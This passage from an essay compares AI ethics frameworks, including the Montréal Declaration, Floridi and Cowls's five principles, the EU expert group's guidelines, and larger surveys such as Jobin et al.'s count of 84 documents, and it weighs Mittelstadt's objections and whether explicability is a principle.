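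The Declaration is more lenient about blame. Under 9.5, if a system causes damage but is proven reliable and was used as intended, it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. The glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, so on a literal reading a system that failed 49% of the time could qualify. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since 8.3 sets strict reliability requirements before a system goes on the market, but their wording leaves a serious ambiguity.

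Floridi and Cowls want to know whom to hold accountable after a serious failure. This conflicts with 9.5 if accountability means blame, but a company can compensate a victim without being at fault. AI4People suggested compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI, which could pay for the damage in such a case. Both texts support accountability, but readers cannot tell from the label alone how they would treat an accident that was nobody's fault.

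### Open research and dangerous algorithms

Sorting also hides conflicts within the Declaration. Sub-principle 5.10 states that AI research should remain "open and accessible to all," but under 8.2 it is prudent to restrict access to an algorithm when its misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety.

Suppose a university laboratory develops an algorithm for finding medicines and discovers that it can also design poisons. In the five-principle framework, openness about the algorithm would probably come under explicability or justice, and the danger under non-maleficence. A reader would see the conflict between the principles but have no guidance on resolving it.

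The Declaration gives the laboratory somewhat more guidance. Because one principle limits another, the researchers can treat 8.2 as an exception to 5.10 and ask whether misuse is both dangerous and likely. If it is, they might publish their findings and withhold the algorithm. If misuse is unlikely but could kill thousands of people, 8.2 does not clearly apply. The researchers would then have to rely on the general duty of prudence, which requires them to anticipate harm and take appropriate measures but does not specify whether to publish.

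## Adoption, larger comparisons and objections, 2019 to 2026

At the end of their 2019 paper, Floridi and Cowls write that the European Commission's expert group on AI "largely adopted" their framework in its ethics guidelines. They add that the guidelines influenced the recommendation on AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and so reached 42 countries. Their table marks both documents under all five principles.

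### The European guidelines

The Commission set up the expert group in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Floridi was a member, as he disclosed in the 2019 paper.

The claim of adoption clearly holds for the first version of the European guidelines. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, and credits AI4People with proposing and justifying them. A footnote names the six documents behind the framework, including the Montréal Declaration of 2017. The group published the draft on 18 December 2018, two weeks after Montréal had replaced the seven sentences of its 2017 version.

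The group kept the five headings but sorted some values differently. AI4People had put dignity under beneficence, but the group derived autonomy from dignity, reasoning that people have value in themselves and should therefore be free to make choices about their own lives. It listed threats to the democratic process under non-maleficence, although democracy also appears among the goods that beneficent AI could protect. It also suggested that avoiding harm could include harm to animals, which restores some of the scope that Montréal's well-being principle lost in the synthesis.

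The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 drop beneficence, leaving four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, lists beneficence among the points the members found most controversial. She does not give their arguments, but she reports that opinions on these points often did not divide by interest group. That makes it unlikely that companies simply resisted a duty to do good.

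Part of beneficence survives in the seven more concrete requirements that the group derived from its four principles, one of which is societal and environmental well-being. Floridi and Cowls may have given the guidelines a mark for beneficence because of this requirement or because of the draft, since they cite both versions. The mark is defensible either way, but the table doesn't show that the group had removed beneficence from its list of principles. The guidelines kept four of the five principles, two of them under new names, so "largely adopted" is a fair description.

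Because Floridi sat on the group, its choice is weak evidence that outsiders found the framework convincing. He could not have imposed it, though. According to Smuha, the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, and no member used the option to write a dissenting opinion. The group also removed beneficence, which suggests that its members felt free to depart from AI4People.

The evidence that the framework influenced the OECD is weaker. Floridi and Cowls refer readers to their table, but five marks there can show only that a document covers the same subjects. The Asilomar principles also have five marks, and they appeared more than a year before the first version of the framework, so it could not have influenced them.

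EU lawmakers cited the European guidelines in the preamble to the AI Act of 2024, describing them as containing seven non-binding ethical principles. The group had originally called these principles requirements. Transparency and accountability are separate principles in this list, whereas Floridi and Cowls had combined them as explicability.

### Larger samples, longer lists

Six documents are a small sample, and other researchers soon compared many more. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 sets of principles, including the Montréal draft. They chose keywords for ten topics and used a language model trained on news text to find words with similar meanings. A document counted as covering a topic if it contained any of that topic's words. Only one of the 27 documents covered all ten topics.

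The topics differ considerably from the five principles. "Humanity" covers well-being, dignity and freedom, so it combines beneficence with much of autonomy. Collaboration and superintelligence are topics, but democracy is not. A literal search with these keywords would place Montréal's call for "informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate" under collaboration and, because of the word "informed", under privacy.

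Zeng and colleagues were aware of such problems. They pointed out that "race" can refer to an arms race or to racial bias, and that the Asilomar authors worried about AI systems that improve themselves, while Japan's AI society asked its researchers to improve themselves. Their first example of what a shared vocabulary leaves out was Montréal's concern for "all sentient creatures". They concluded that no existing set of principles was complete and that linking them was better than adopting one.

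Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched websites, Google results and reference lists until April 2019 and found 84 documents on AI ethics, including AI4People's article and all six of its sources. One researcher read the documents and tagged the relevant passages, and two then grouped the tags on ethical principles under 11 headings. The team overlapped with AI4People, since Vayena had co-written the November 2018 article.

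The table shows how many documents mention each of the 11 principles. The last column is an attempt to fit them into the five-principle framework, based on how Floridi and Cowls describe their principles.

| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Likely place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explicability |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Justice |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Non-maleficence |
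| Responsibility | 60 | Explicability |
| Privacy | 47 | Non-maleficence |
| Beneficence | 41 | Beneficence |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Autonomy |
| Trust | 28 | No clear place |
| Sustainability | 14 | Beneficence |
| Dignity | 13 | Beneficence |
| Solidarity | 6 | Justice |

Jobin and colleagues also report convergence on five principles, the top five in the table, but only justice and non-maleficence are among Floridi and Cowls's five. Much of the difference comes from how finely each team divided the material. Floridi and Cowls combine transparency and responsibility under explicability, for instance, and treat privacy as part of non-maleficence.

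The low counts for beneficence and autonomy are harder to explain. Floridi and Cowls found each of their principles in almost every document they analysed, but in the larger set of 84, fewer than half mention beneficence and only 40% mention autonomy. The coding may explain part of the difference. The codes for autonomy include consent, choice and self-determination, but not human control over machines, which is central to the "decide-to-delegate" model. A document that only required an off switch might therefore not have been counted as mentioning autonomy.

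Two later surveys produced different lists. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) sorted 36 documents into eight themes, and *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) found 17 principles in 200 guidelines. Zeng and colleagues had ten topics for 27 documents, so a larger sample does not necessarily produce a longer list. Researchers decide how broad to make each heading based on what they want the list for. Someone writing recommendations for governments may prefer five headings, while someone studying how rarely documents mention solidarity needs a separate heading for it.

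The results of such comparisons also depend on who wrote the documents. Zeng and colleagues found that companies wrote more about collaboration, and less about privacy and security, than governments and academics did. Companies issued 19 of the 84 documents in the larger survey but none of Floridi and Cowls's six, although some companies are members of the Partnership on AI, which issued one of the six.

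### Which Montréal text the surveys used

Jobin and colleagues seem to have coded the draft of the Montréal Declaration, although the final version had been out for over two months when they visited the website in February 2019. They date the Declaration to 3 November 2017 and quote the phrase "all sentient creatures", which is the draft's wording. Montréal is not among the six documents they cite on solidarity. The final text has a separate solidarity principle, so coding it would have raised the count to seven.

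Their reading also bears on Montréal's doubtful mark for explicability. They distinguish documents meant to clarify who is responsible or legally liable from documents that focus on the processes that may lead to harm, and they put Montréal in the second group. This supports the view that the draft's responsibility principle was about prevention and contained little on who should answer for damage. They also don't cite Montréal in their discussion of transparency, but this is weaker evidence because they cite only about two-thirds of the 73 documents there.

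### What agreement on words can show

Jobin and colleagues found that 73 of 84 documents mention transparency, but they found much less agreement on what it requires. Some authors want companies to disclose source code, others want explanations in non-technical language, and others want to know about the data or the limits of a system. Authors also differ on who should be responsible for AI, naming developers, designers, institutions or whole industries, and they disagree on whether an AI system could ever be accountable in the way a person is.

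Principles that look compatible on a list can also conflict in practice. Jobin and colleagues give the example that developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who control their own data may refuse to contribute. A company that endorsed both fairness and privacy would still have to decide how to handle this conflict.

Some of the resemblance to medical ethics comes from the method. Jobin and colleagues took their headings partly from the ethics literature, and a document could count towards non-maleficence by mentioning security or safety. The count of 60 therefore does not mean that 60 groups independently arrived at a principle from medicine. The team also infers from the larger number of references to harm that the AI community puts preventing harm before doing good. The counts don't establish this, since people may write more about harm because it is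 easier to specify.

Floridi and Cowls admit that their six documents came either from global initiatives or from Western liberal democracies. They say the framework would benefit from other perspectives, particularly China's, and they reject the idea that ethics is a European speciality.

The sample of 84 documents still had this problem. The United States issued 20 of them and the United Kingdom 14. The Montréal Declaration was the only one from Canada, and no African or South American country had one of its own. The team accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, which excluded anything available only in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish. Zeng and colleagues, who work in Beijing, included the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles from their own institute. They argued that most lists put humans at the centre and should also account for future AI. Few of the Western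 documents take that view, so a broader sample might change the principles rather than only add examples of them.

### Mittelstadt's objection

Mittelstadt accepts that many lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics, but he gives four reasons for doubting that the principles will work as well for AI.

First, doctors and patients share a basic aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a legal and professional duty to serve the patient's interests. Most AI developers work for companies, whose main duty is to their shareholders. An engineer at a bank, for example, has no comparable duty to a mortgage applicant. This difference weakens Floridi and Cowls's comparison of developers with doctors.

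Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has revised it as values changed and scandals became public. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does. They may never meet the people their systems harm, or even learn of the harm.

Mittelstadt's third point is that AI lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice. Researchers have devised ways to bring values into the design of technology but have tried them mostly in universities, where there is less pressure to save time and money.

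A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. Other research suggests that codes change behaviour only when organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

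He therefore warns against celebrating a consensus that may "hide deep political and normative disagreement." People with different political views can sincerely interpret fairness and dignity differently. One bank might call its mortgage software fair because it applies the same criteria to everyone, while another might call its software fair because it approves similar shares of applicants from rich and poor districts. Both could sign the Montréal draft, the five principles or the European guidelines without changing anything.

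Floridi and Cowls concede part of this. They write that the meaning of each principle is contested, that documents often use similar terms for different things, and that the convergence "demands caution". They claim only that the framework can serve as an "architecture" within which others develop laws, standards and practices for particular sectors. This seems a reasonable ambition given Mittelstadt's example of medicine, since hospitals too rely on more specific rules. They still disagree with Mittelstadt about how much the convergence matters. Floridi and Cowls call it "impressive and reassuring", while Mittelstadt thinks the hard work begins only when people try to apply the principles and discover what they disagree about. He would like governments to consider licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with areas such as police facial recognition.

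The European group's experience supports both sides. Its members moved from principles to requirements and then to a list of practical questions for developers, much as Floridi and Cowls envisaged. But Smuha reports that the group had planned to test the questions on real cases before publishing them and ran out of time.

The members also had to settle a conflict that the short list had left open. They state in the final guidelines that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be balanced against other goals. If no acceptable trade-off exists, developers should not proceed with the system in that form. The European group used Beauchamp and Childress's vocabulary but departed on this point from their method, which lets any principle give way to a stronger obligation.

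### Is explicability a principle?

Mittelstadt's objection applies to all five principles, but explicability also faces a separate objection, that it may be only a means of achieving the other four. Floridi himself made a version of this argument in 2009, when he and Matteo Turilli wrote that transparency is not an ethical principle but "a proethical condition for enabling or impairing other ethical practices or principles". Jobin and colleagues quote this passage and think it could help to explain why transparency tops their list, since people with very different aims can all have a use for it.

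Floridi and Cowls's case for explicability fits this description well because it rests on how explicability supports the other four principles. Medicine offers a precedent for leaving it off the list, since Beauchamp and Childress treat a doctor's duty to disclose information as part of respect for autonomy. A means can also cause harm, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI warned in its draft that transparency can enable misuse, as when a fraudster learns which transactions a bank's software ignores.

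There are also reasons to keep explicability as a principle. The 2009 argument concerned transparency, which is closer to intelligibility than to accountability. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly stops a woman's payments and the agency corrects the error within a day. She may still feel entitled to know who was responsible, even if knowing brings her no further benefit. Many people would say the agency owes her an answer, and not only to prevent the next mistake.

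There is also a practical argument for making explicability a separate principle, since developers might easily overlook it if the other four principles only implied it. Doctors can usually give some reason for their advice, so medical ethicists could assume that an explanation was possible. Floridi and Cowls point out that the workings of AI, by contrast, are often invisible or unintelligible to all but experts. The European group seems to have had no difficulty combining the two views, as its draft listed explicability as a principle and also called it a precondition for informed consent.

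The practical argument justifies a separate heading for explicability, but it does not show that explicability has the same moral standing as the other four principles. Its absence from the Montréal draft is a serious gap if it is a basic principle, but if it is mainly a means, the drafters left out only one way of reaching ends they had mostly named already.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still had not settled on one list in 2025 and 2026. Some papers kept the five principles or extended them, while others used the 11 headings of Jobin and colleagues or the 17 of Corrêa and colleagues. The choice can affect what researchers notice. Someone assessing a care robot like Soline's has to ask about solidarity when using the list of 11, but could easily overlook it when using the five principles.
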